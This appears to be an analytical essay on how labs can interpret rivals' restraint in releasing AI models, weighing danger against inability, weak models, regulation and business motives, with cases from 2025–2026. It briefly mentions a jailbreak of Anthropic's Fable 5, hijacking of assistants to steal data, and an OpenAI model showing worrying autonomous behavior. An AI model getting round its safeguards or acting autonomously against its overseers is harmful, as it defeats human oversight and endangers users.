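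METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration." The two versions' central estimates were close, so this looks more like favorable wording than concealed alarm. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Because of this wording, a rival that read only the public report would have overestimated Anthropic's confidence that it was below that threshold.

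### What rivals gain

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." The public loses most of METR's best evidence because competitors would also read it. The concern is partly about trade secrets, but if AI is speeding up AI research, a description of how Anthropic does it could also be dangerous because it would help every other lab go faster. OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2019 when it published its detector for GPT-2's text, which helped researchers but also anyone trying to evade detection.

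Competitors still learn something from the conclusions. A lab that measures its own acceleration can compare it with METR's estimate, which members of the public can't do. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment led many people to expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, sooner than they had previously. A lab that learns this might become more cautious, or it might hurry to avoid falling behind.

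METR did not try to establish why Anthropic had held back any particular model, though that is what a rival deciding on its own release most needs to know. An embedded evaluator could often say whether the company had finished the model and whether its safety tests had come out badly, without revealing research methods. An evaluator could also have settled whether Anthropic's six-week training delay was an ordinary gap between training runs. In the five-lab example with other motives at 50%, a reliable answer about one rival's tests would move the optimist's confidence from 44% to either 27% or 77%.

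Answers from an evaluator are more credible than a competitor's account, because the evaluator has less to gain by exaggerating the danger. Publishing them might also avoid some of the antitrust risk that Felstead describes. But evaluators need access to the model, and a company may not want to confirm that it has finished one. If several labs rely on METR's findings, their decisions to hold back will also be less independent.

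Labs have begun to publish some figures with one another in mind. On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Perplexity figures could help a rival judge whether a developer had a comparable model to withhold, though they don't show how dangerous the developer thinks its model is.

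## Could the rival have released the model at all?

A rival's restraint is normally evidence of danger only if the rival could have released the model. But from outside, a company with nothing to release looks the same as one that is holding a model back. Economists have studied a similar problem in financial markets, where investors must decide what to infer when a company says nothing.

### What silence reveals

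In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why withholding information can reveal it. Suppose a company might be worth anything from $0 to $100 million, with every value equally likely. Everyone knows that its manager knows the true value and could prove it at no cost. If all such managers kept quiet, investors would value each company at $50 million, so managers whose companies were worth more would disclose their value. Investors would then value each remaining company at $25 million, so managers whose companies were worth more than that would disclose too. This continues until only managers of worthless companies have no reason to disclose.

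The argument fails if the manager might not know the figure. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the explanation that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so some managers with bad news can safely keep quiet.

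Suppose there is a 75% chance that the manager knows what the company is worth. Managers who know it is worth more than about $33 million will disclose the figure, and those who know it is worth less will stay silent. Investors will value a silent company at $33 million, because half of the silent managers have nothing to report and investors can't tell them from the half who are withholding a low figure. As investors become surer that managers are informed, fewer informed managers stay silent. At 96%, the only informed managers who do are those whose companies are worth less than about $17 million.

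An AI company with no powerful model to release has a reason to hide that fact, while one that is holding such a model back usually has good news for investors. If every lab with a powerful unreleased model announced it, observers could infer that a silent lab had none. But competitors would learn from an announcement what is possible, and thieves would learn what to steal, so some labs with strong models have a reason to keep quiet. As long as some do, a lab without one can also stay silent and appear cautious.

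### A simple calculation

Let *a* be the chance that a rival has the model and *c* the chance that a lab that has it judges it too risky to release. Assume for now that a lab releases any model that it judges safe. A rival can then fail to release for only two reasons. Either it has no model, which has probability 1 − *a*, or it has one and thinks it too risky, which has probability *ac*. The chance that a non-release reflects a judgment of danger is therefore

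*ac* / (1 − *a* + *ac*).

In the five-lab example, the step is as likely to be bad as good, so *c* is 0.5 before any lab looks at its own tests. A rival without a model affects the optimist's reasoning in the same way as a rival with another motive.

| Chance that a rival has the model (*a*) | Chance that its non-release reflects a judgment of danger | Likelihood ratio of its non-release | Optimist's confidence that the step is good after four such rivals hold back |
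|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25% | 1.29 | 52% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 1.74 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 2.38 | 8% |
| 1 | 100% | 3 | 4% |

The second column is also the chance that the rival has the model, given that it hasn't released it. A rival that seemed 40% likely to have the model before the release date is only 25% likely to have it if the date passes without a release. So non-release is evidence that the rival doesn't have the model, as well as evidence that the model is dangerous.

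A rival's silence becomes more informative as time passes. If the rival is a few months behind the leader, *a* might be 0.4 when the leader finishes its model and 0.9 half a year later. An optimist that gives as much weight to the rival's silence in the first month as in the sixth will be too worried at first.

The result also depends on how often labs find their models too risky. If *c* is only 0.1, the chance that a non-release reflects a judgment of danger is 6% when *a* is 0.4 and 47% when *a* is 0.9.

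### No model

The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for its reasoning model R1, and many people expected a successor, R2, that May, but it didn't appear. In August the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators had encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, the company could not complete a successful training run on the Huawei chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

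DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) relays the view of three Financial Times sources that Huawei's chips were the main reason for the delay. KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025) adds that labeling the training data took longer than planned.

DeepSeek probably hadn't grown nervous about openly releasing a stronger model, though a competitor that knew only the dates could have thought so. A week after the report, DeepSeek released another open model, V3.1, which it had tuned for Chinese chips and priced to undercut OpenAI (Goldman, 2025, *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*).

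Elon Musk's Grok 5 is a more recent example. Musk said in 2025 that it would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure, and planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. It had still not been released in December, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) ("How strong can Grok 5 really be?"). Musk's engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running models from scratch. In November he conceded that a test version of the previous generation, Grok 4.8, was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A chip shortage probably doesn't explain the delay, since the data center training Grok 5 also supplies computing power to Anthropic under agreements covering about 325,000 Nvidia processors.

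### A disappointing model

A company can also finish a model and find that it isn't good enough to sell. Meta planned to release Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, in April 2025, then in June, then in the fall or later. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that engineers were struggling to improve the model and that staff questioned whether it was enough of an advance over earlier versions to justify a release, according to Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025). Nusca (2025) points out in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

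By July, The New York Times was reporting that Meta had finished training Behemoth but had held it back because of poor internal performance. The teams working on Behemoth had stopped running new tests, and Meta was considering a closed model instead, according to the report, which is quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*. By August, Meta had abandoned Behemoth and was building a new model from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025).

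Without the leaks, Meta's behavior would have looked very much like caution. A company known for publishing its models' weights had trained its most powerful model yet, declined to publish it, and begun to discuss keeping future models closed. Meta didn't claim to be acting out of caution. A spokesperson told TechCrunch for *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically."

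Meta had the same trouble in March 2026 with a model code-named Avocado. According to a New York Times report quoted by Slashdot, Avocado did better than Google's Gemini 2.5 in internal tests but worse than Gemini 3.0, so Meta delayed its release from March to at least May, and its AI leaders discussed licensing Gemini in the meantime.

Google also missed a release target that summer. In May 2026, it said that it was already using Gemini 3.5 Pro internally, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues* notes, and that it expected to release the model in June. In July, Bloomberg cited ten current and former employees who said that the model was months behind schedule, largely because of its coding ability. Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026) adds that Google had updated the training data in late June to fix this,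 with disappointing results. In early September, Google's website still listed the model as "coming soon." By then, according to Fortune (2026), the company had discarded several internal candidates because they did not improve enough on its cheaper Flash models.

In July, Google also offered a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, only to governments and selected partners, as Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) reports. Flash Cyber finds and fixes software vulnerabilities, and Google might have limited access to it out of concern about misuse. That concern apparently doesn't explain the absence of 3.5 Pro, so a competitor interpreting Google's restraint that month would have had to consider the two models separately.

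These cases show that *a* has to be the chance that a rival has a model it would release if it thought it safe, not just the chance that it has finished one. Suppose an outsider is 95% sure that the model exists, and sees a 60% chance that an existing model is good enough to sell and a 90% chance that the company could run such a model for its customers. Then *a* is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.51. With *c* at 0.5, the chance that a non-release reflects a judgment of danger is 34%. An outsider who considered only whether the model existed would put that chance at 90%.

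Flagship models are late often enough that 60% may not be too pessimistic. The Wall Street Journal's article on Behemoth's troubles, *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model*, noted that OpenAI's GPT-5, once expected around mid-2024, was also late. It also mentioned Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger model that Anthropic had said in 2024 it was working on.

### Too little computing power

A company may have an excellent model but too few chips to run it for everyone who wants it. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions for Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had outgrown its computing power, though existing customers kept their access. A company that foresaw such a shortage might first release its model to a few selected users. This is one proposed explanation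 for the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview.

A chip shortage is partly a company's choice, because it decides how to divide its chips between customers and research. A shortage is also a poor explanation for withholding a model's weights, since anyone who downloads them runs the model on their own hardware.

### OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was preparing to publish a model's weights for the first time since GPT-2, but it postponed the release twice. In June, Altman said the team needed more time because of an unexpected technical breakthrough, according to ActuIA. On July 11, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas," saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*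 (2025) reports that Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, called the model "phenomenal" but said the standard for an open release was high.

Samaa TV noted that Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on the same day. In *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model*, a Hacker News thread posted by martinald (2025), one commenter wondered whether the timing was a coincidence, since releasing a middling model would do OpenAI too much harm. Another suspected that talk of safety tests was marketing.

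OpenAI clearly had a model, since it had planned to publish it within days, and it did not need chips to serve it. The remaining explanations are that the model was dangerous or that it was disappointing. The commenters' theory requires OpenAI to have reacted to Kimi K2 within hours or known about it in advance. But OpenAI had postponed the same model a month earlier for a reason unrelated to safety, so it is reasonable to suspect that the model was unfinished or uncompetitive.

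*OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI released the model in two sizes on August 5. Twenty-five days would have been enough for more tests or some late improvements, so the date doesn't settle the question. But even if Altman's explanation was entirely true, the release shows that OpenAI had been unsure whether the model was safe and had not concluded that it was dangerous. A competitor that took the July delay as evidence against the model's safety should have reversed its conclusion in August.

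### When inability results from earlier caution

A rival's lack of a model can still provide information about danger, because the rival may have decided not to build one after judging it dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues raise this possibility as a problem for majority voting. If only those able to take the step can vote, the voters are disproportionately people who liked the idea enough to prepare for it. An optimistic lab introduces the same bias if it ignores every rival without a model.

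The calculation can include such rivals. Let *b* be the share of labs without the model that lack it because they thought building it was unwise. The chance that a non-release reflects a judgment of danger, past or present, becomes

[*ac* + (1 − *a*)*b*] / (1 − *a* + *ac*).

When *a* is 0.4, *c* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, this is 40%, compared with 25% when *b* is zero.

However, a lab's old decision to give up on a technology deserves less weight than a recent decision to slow down. A lab that gave up three years ago never tested the model its rival now wants to release, and was probably judging the technology in general. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said it would slow development of a model called Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If the slowdown had lasted a year, OpenAI would have had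 no finished Astra to release, and an outsider who checked only for a finished model would not have learned that missing safeguards were the reason.

### Telling inability from caution

A company can show that it has a model by publishing test results. OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, went further and stated that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Later that month OpenAI slowed the rollout of another new model after tests revealed worrying autonomous behavior, as AP (2026) reported. Because OpenAI named a specific finding about a specific model in both cases, outsiders are much less likely to think it had nothing to release than if it had stayed silent without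 explanation.

But companies choose which results to publish. Meta publicly claimed that Behemoth beat competitors' models on some tests, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Delays Rollout of Behemoth AI Model Amid Performance Concerns*, while its staff doubted the model was worth releasing. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, Fortune (2026) treated the company's benchmark results as provisional pending checks by independent experts.

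Selected users can provide that check. Google said in July 2026 that it was testing Gemini 3.5 Pro with partners, who could judge its quality, though companies often require testers to keep quiet. Insiders also told reporters about the problems with Behemoth, R2, Avocado and Gemini 3.5 Pro, usually within a few months of the planned release. If a large company withholds a model for half a year and no such story appears, that is weak evidence that the model works.

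A later release can show that a lab already had a model when it appeared to hold back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after Axios reported the slowdown, so OpenAI must have had a model in August. A longer gap makes this evidence weaker, because the company may have built something better in the meantime. Meta abandoned Behemoth and started again, so no later release could show that Behemoth had been good enough.

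If a lab with fewer chips and less experience independently builds a comparable model, a silent rival with more of both could probably have built one too. An optimist that therefore raises *a* from 0.4 to 0.9 should also raise its estimate of the chance that the rival is silent because it judged the model dangerous, from 25% to 82%. But if the smaller lab releases its copy, the optimist no longer decides alone whether such a model becomes public. Replication helps most when the copy stays private but other labs hear about it, as OpenAI did in 2019 when more than five groups told it they had reproduced GPT-2.

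## Did a law or a government stop the release?

A company may hold back a finished, marketable model because of a law or a government. Laws differ from place to place, so it helps to compare where a model is released. If a company sells a model in the United States but withholds it from the European Union on the same day, the model's danger can't explain the difference, because the model is the same in both places.

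A competitor that overlooks this can mistake evidence that a step is good for evidence that it is bad. Suppose the optimist in the five-lab example looks only at Europe, where none of its four rivals offers a comparable model. If it counts their absence as four judgments of danger, its confidence that the step is good falls to 4%. But if one of the four sells its model everywhere else, that rival has taken the step, so its conduct has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 instead of 3, and the optimist's confidence should be 25%. If all four sell their models elsewhere, it should be over 99%.

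### Products that companies withheld from the European Union

Three European laws matter most here. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what companies may do with personal data. According to the Brazilian legal site Migalhas, the AI Act covers whether an AI system is safe, transparent and compatible with fundamental rights, while the Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers whether a dominant platform is using its position to keep competitors out. The DMA calls dominant platforms gatekeepers.

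| Product | Withheld from the EU | Law at issue | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | June 2023 | GDPR | Launched in July 2023, after changes |
| Meta AI | June 2024 | GDPR | Text-only version launched in March 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | June 2024 | DMA | Arrived in April 2025 |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | July 2024 | GDPR | Licence still excluded the EU in April 2025 |
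| OpenAI's Sora | December 2024 | OpenAI did not specify | Arrived in February 2025 |
| Live Translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | DMA | Arrived a few months later |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | June 2026 | DMA | No arrival announced by mid-November 2026 |

The Irish Data Protection Commission delayed the European launch of Bard, Google's first rival to ChatGPT, when Bard was already available in 180 countries, according to Business Post's *EU launch of Google’s AI tool delayed by Irish regulator*. Google had told the regulator in May 2023 that it planned to launch in June. The regulator replied with detailed questions, and Google paused the launch. In mid-June, Silicon Republic quoted the regulator's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, as saying that his office had not seen a data protection impact assessment, a company's analysis of the risks to people's privacy. Before Bard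 launched in Europe on July 13, Google explained more about how it worked, changed the controls it gave users, and agreed to send the regulator a report after three months (The Irish Times, 2023).

The regulator's questions were about personal data, but even after the delay ended, *Google launches ChatGPT rival Bard in EU, Brazil* (2023), an AFP story in The Star, linked it to the EU's plans to regulate AI. The AI Act did not enter into force until August 2024. A competitor relying on that story would have thought Google was holding back because of rules about dangerous AI. Google's announcement, *Bard’s latest update*, didn't mention the delay and presented the company's talks with privacy regulators as part of its "bold and responsible approach to AI."

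Meta's case began with a similar dispute in June 2024, when the Irish regulator asked it to postpone training its models on European adults' public posts. Meta then shelved the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, saying that without local data it could offer only a second-rate product. The following month, it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable.

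The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, put this into practice. It gave people domiciled in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Fear of misuse is a poor explanation for these terms, because they kept the models from law-abiding European companies but not from criminals, who could download the weights and ignore the licence. Meta also let Europeans use its largest text-only model, which has 405 billion parameters, while denying them multimodal models with 11 billion and 90 billion.

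OpenAI released its video generator, Sora, in the EU more than two months after the United States and said little about why. Even without knowing which law caused the delay, an outsider can tell from the US release that OpenAI thought Sora was safe enough to sell to Americans.

### Siri AI on Macs but not on iPhones

Apple provided an even closer comparison in June 2026. Its *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) announced that the new Siri would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU that year, but would come to Macs and the Vision Pro headset. Mayo (2026), in *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU*, points out that the DMA's gatekeeper rules don't cover Macs or the Vision Pro. Someone in the EU with a Mac and an iPhone would therefore get Siri AI only on the Mac, and neither the model nor the country could explain the difference.

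Apple did say it was worried about danger. It said European regulators wanted it to let any company's assistant read and send a user's messages, make purchases and act inside any app. Apple noted that researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. But these dangers come from opening the iPhone to other assistants, which the law would require if Apple launched its own. They don't suggest that Siri AI is unsafe, and Apple evidently doesn't think it is, since it sells Siri AI to Europeans with Macs.

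The European Commission, which enforces the DMA, denies that the law stopped the release. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only." Apple says it offered to build a secure intermediary for other assistants and phase it in over 18 months, with Siri AI available in the meantime. Regnier described this as a request for an 18-month exemption, and compared granting it to a police officer excusing a driver from the speed limit.

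The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* also says that the relevant article of the DMA requires gatekeepers to give other companies the same access to an operating system's features as their own services have, but does not ban any product. In August, *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) noted how much this differed from what Apple had been saying since June.

The two accounts are compatible. The law allowed Apple to launch Siri AI on a condition, and Apple refused the condition. Laws often make a release more burdensome instead of forbidding it, so "did a law stop the release?" doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer. Whoever is right, a competitor that wants to know whether Siri AI is dangerous needs to know only that Apple would have released it on iPhones if the condition had not applied.

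### Withholding a product to weaken the rules

Some of Apple's critics suspect that it withholds products to put pressure on regulators. The European consumer organization BEUC argues that Apple is trying to delay and obstruct compliance with the DMA, using privacy as a pretext. It points out that Apple blamed the DMA for withholding Live Translation but released the feature in the EU a few months later. Apple Intelligence had similarly been held back before it reached European iPhones in April 2025 (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). BEUC also thinks the proposed 18 months would have been long enough for Siri AI to gain a head start over other assistants.

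A late release is weak evidence that Apple's delay was a tactic, because its engineers may have needed the time to comply. A release with both the product and the rules unchanged would be stronger evidence. Bard's delay doesn't look like a tactic by this test, because Google changed the product before launching it. Siri AI's delay looks more like one, since Apple asked the regulator for a concession and, when the regulator refused, blamed the law in an announcement to customers. But the Commission itself has given a less tactical explanation, that Apple was "simply unable" to give other companies access in a way that met European privacy and security standards (Euronews, 2026).

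If Apple was using Siri AI to bargain, the tactic has not yet worked. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on June 30, but *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the assistant was still blocked on iPhones. Apple announced Siri AI in more languages in late October, but none of its newsroom headlines up to November 13 mentioned European iPhones.

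Restraint is even less useful as evidence of danger when a company may be withholding a product to bargain with a regulator. It puts the most pressure on the regulator by withholding something that people want and don't fear. Google may soon have the opportunity to do this. According to Wolters Kluwer, the European Commission has ordered it to open Android to competing AI assistants by 2027. If Google then keeps some features off European phones, a rival should consider the order a more likely reason than any danger in the features.

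### Whether a law can track danger

Legal restraint may still be informative, because legislators write laws to prevent harm. The Irish data protection regulator's questions led Google to change Bard, so the delay was some evidence that Bard's privacy controls had been inadequate. A competitor with similar controls had reason to check them. But the delay was not evidence about whether a chatbot could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

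The AI Act is a better candidate. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025, and its timetable allows the Commission to enforce them with fines from a year later. Developers must document how they built a model and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong to this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A company whose model did badly in safety tests might keep it out of Europe rather than give a regulator the results.

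That would make absence from Europe evidence that the model is dangerous, but usually weaker evidence than selling it elsewhere is that the model is safe. Suppose companies that sell a model elsewhere avoid Europe 30% of the time if it is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. Avoiding Europe then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of danger. Selling elsewhere has a ratio of 1/3, so the combined ratio is 0.5. A rival that saw both should still become more confident that the model is safe.

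The cases in the table don't fit the theory well. No company gave the AI Act as its reason. Meta also did nearly the opposite of what a company avoiding the Act would do. It offered Europeans a text-only Llama model well above the threshold of 10^25 operations and withheld its multimodal models, which were below it. The Act's duties were still a year away then, so Meta's choice is only weak evidence about how companies behave now that the duties apply.

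An outsider who suspects that a company is hiding test results can check what it publishes in other countries. A company that reports its tests in detail in the United States has little left to hide from the European Commission. The suspicion is more reasonable if the company publishes no results anywhere and also does not release its model in Europe.

### The Commerce Department's directive of June 12, 2026

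In the summer of 2026, the US government intervened directly in two releases. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power against Anthropic.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after the company released Fable 5. It cited national security and required Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

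The shutdown went further than the directive, which did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic said it cut them off to make sure it complied, presumably because it couldn't sort its customers by nationality in one evening. A company responding to a law or an order can therefore restrict more than the authorities demanded, and an outsider might wrongly attribute the extra restrictions to the company's own worries.

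Anthropic did not think the models had a serious flaw, though someone who saw only that they had disappeared could easily have thought the company had discovered one and recalled them. As Anthropic understood it, the government was concerned about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that consisted mainly of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any jailbreak. It believed that applying this standard for recalls across the industry would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers.

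A company has an interest in blaming a recall on the government, so independent confirmation matters. In this case, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The directive also affected Europe. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it within days. An observer who inferred from the Bard and Siri cases that European law was responsible would have been wrong.

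The government eased the controls in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners," as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Chatham House notes that all of them were American. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. In a public post quoted by Fortune (2026), he said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which is a broader aim than preventing cyberattacks.

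### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

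OpenAI complied on June 26 by giving GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies. A competitor that saw only the limited release would have thought OpenAI very cautious, because it had a finished model and paying customers waiting but let almost nobody use it. Since Anthropic had chosen a limited release for Mythos Preview in April, the competitor might also have concluded that two leading labs had independently judged models of this class too dangerous for the public.

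OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) contradicts this. The company wrote, "We believe in broad access," and said it was starting with a small group at the government's request. It did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from the people who needed them. OpenAI had found that Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the "critical" level for cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

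OpenAI also gave a safety reason of its own in the same announcement. It acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way that people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and it cited this uncertainty, along with the jump in Sol's abilities, as its reason for stronger safeguards "and a phased release." Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected a limit of about 20 partners or government approval of each one. So the government's request explains why the first stage was so small, though OpenAI's own caution may be why the release had stages at all.

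It is also hard to tell how much of the delay came from the government's request and how much from OpenAI's own testing plans. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned two more weeks of tests by human experts before the launch. The public might therefore have waited about as long without the government's request, although many more companies would probably have had access in the meantime.

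### Who made the decision

OpenAI and the government both described the company's compliance as voluntary. When Axios' *Scoop* reported on July 7 that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies." The official cited the June 2 order, which rules out mandatory licensing.

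The European Commission says much the same about Siri AI. Like the company, a government that wants to avoid blame for keeping a popular product from its citizens has a reason to attribute the decision to the other side, so outsiders should not rely on either account alone.

OpenAI probably had the formal right to refuse the government's request, but the Commerce Department had just forced a competitor's best models off the market. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who calls the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime." A company under such pressure might comply whatever its own tests had found, so its compliance is almost no evidence about the results of those tests.

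### What the government's own judgment is worth

A government can have private evidence too. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran its own tests of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions.

A competitor should count the government's judgment as one piece of evidence, however many companies the government holds back. Suppose a third lab had a comparable model in late June. The model had passed the lab's own tests, so the lab was 75% confident that releasing it would be good. The lab then saw that the public couldn't use Anthropic's or OpenAI's best models. Suppose also that the government intervenes in 80% of dangerous releases and 40% of safe ones.

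| How the third lab interprets what it sees | Combined likelihood ratio | Confidence that its own release would be good |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs independently judged their models dangerous | 9 | 25% |
| One government intervened, and the labs' own views are unknown | 2 | 60% |
| One government intervened, and Anthropic had judged its model safe enough to release | 0.67 | 82% |
| The same, and OpenAI had judged its model safe enough too | 0.22 | 93% |

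The third row is the most reasonable. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the public when the directive arrived, so its favorable judgment is on record. OpenAI had only said that it preferred broad access, which a company selling a model would say anyway, and it had some doubts of its own.

The figures of 80% and 40% may give the government's judgment too much credit. Anthropic says that it received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The administration was also in a legal dispute with the company, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply-chain risk earlier that year. If the directive was partly a move in that dispute, it is weaker evidence of danger. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes that less likely, since the government had no such dispute with OpenAI and gave the model's capability as its reason. But the developer of a comparable model can measure capability itself,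 so the third lab would have learned little from the government's concern about "Mythos-like" models that it hadn't already learned from its own tests.

How soon a company releases a model once the obstacle is gone is some evidence of what it thought of the risk all along. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after the controls ended, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 two days after the news of its clearance. A company with serious doubts of its own could have used the government's intervention as an excuse to wait longer.

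## Did waiting serve the company's business or reputation?

Even when no law prevents it from acting, a company may prefer to let a competitor go first. It might save money by copying, or it might want the competitor to face the first criticism. Outsiders can rarely observe either motive directly, but each affects when the company stops waiting.

### Why going second can pay

*First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) lists four advantages that late entrants have over pioneers. They can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, and they can wait to learn whether the technology works and whether anyone wants it. A change in technology may open a new way into the market, and established companies are often slow to adapt.

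Suppose developing a new AI product costs the first company $100 million and a later one only $60 million, because the later one can copy. If customers want the product, the first company earns $240 million from it and the later one earns $180 million. If they don't, the first company loses its $100 million, while the company that waited has spent nothing.

| Chance that customers want the product | Expected profit from going first | Expected profit from waiting |
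|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20m | $60m |
| 83% | $100m | $100m |
| 95% | $128m | $114m |

A company gains from waiting only if another goes first. If both wait, neither earns anything, and each hopes the other will go first. Economists call this a war of attrition. The opposite is a preemption race, in which each company hurries to enter before the other. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, model two initially identical companies and find that a war of attrition is more likely when demand is very uncertain. In the table, too, waiting is the better choice when nobody knows whether the product will sell.

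None of these figures depends on how dangerous the product is, so companies in a war of attrition could all hold back from a step that each considers safe.

Business researchers once assumed that companies gained an advantage by moving first, but they have lost confidence in that idea, according to UCLA Anderson Review. It calls Lieberman arguably the field's loudest skeptic, though he has never published an empirical study of the question. Microsoft's Copilot assistant is a recent example of a lost lead. Semafor argues that Microsoft moved first but that the best products then came from elsewhere: ChatGPT for consumers, Claude for coding and Cursor for developers.

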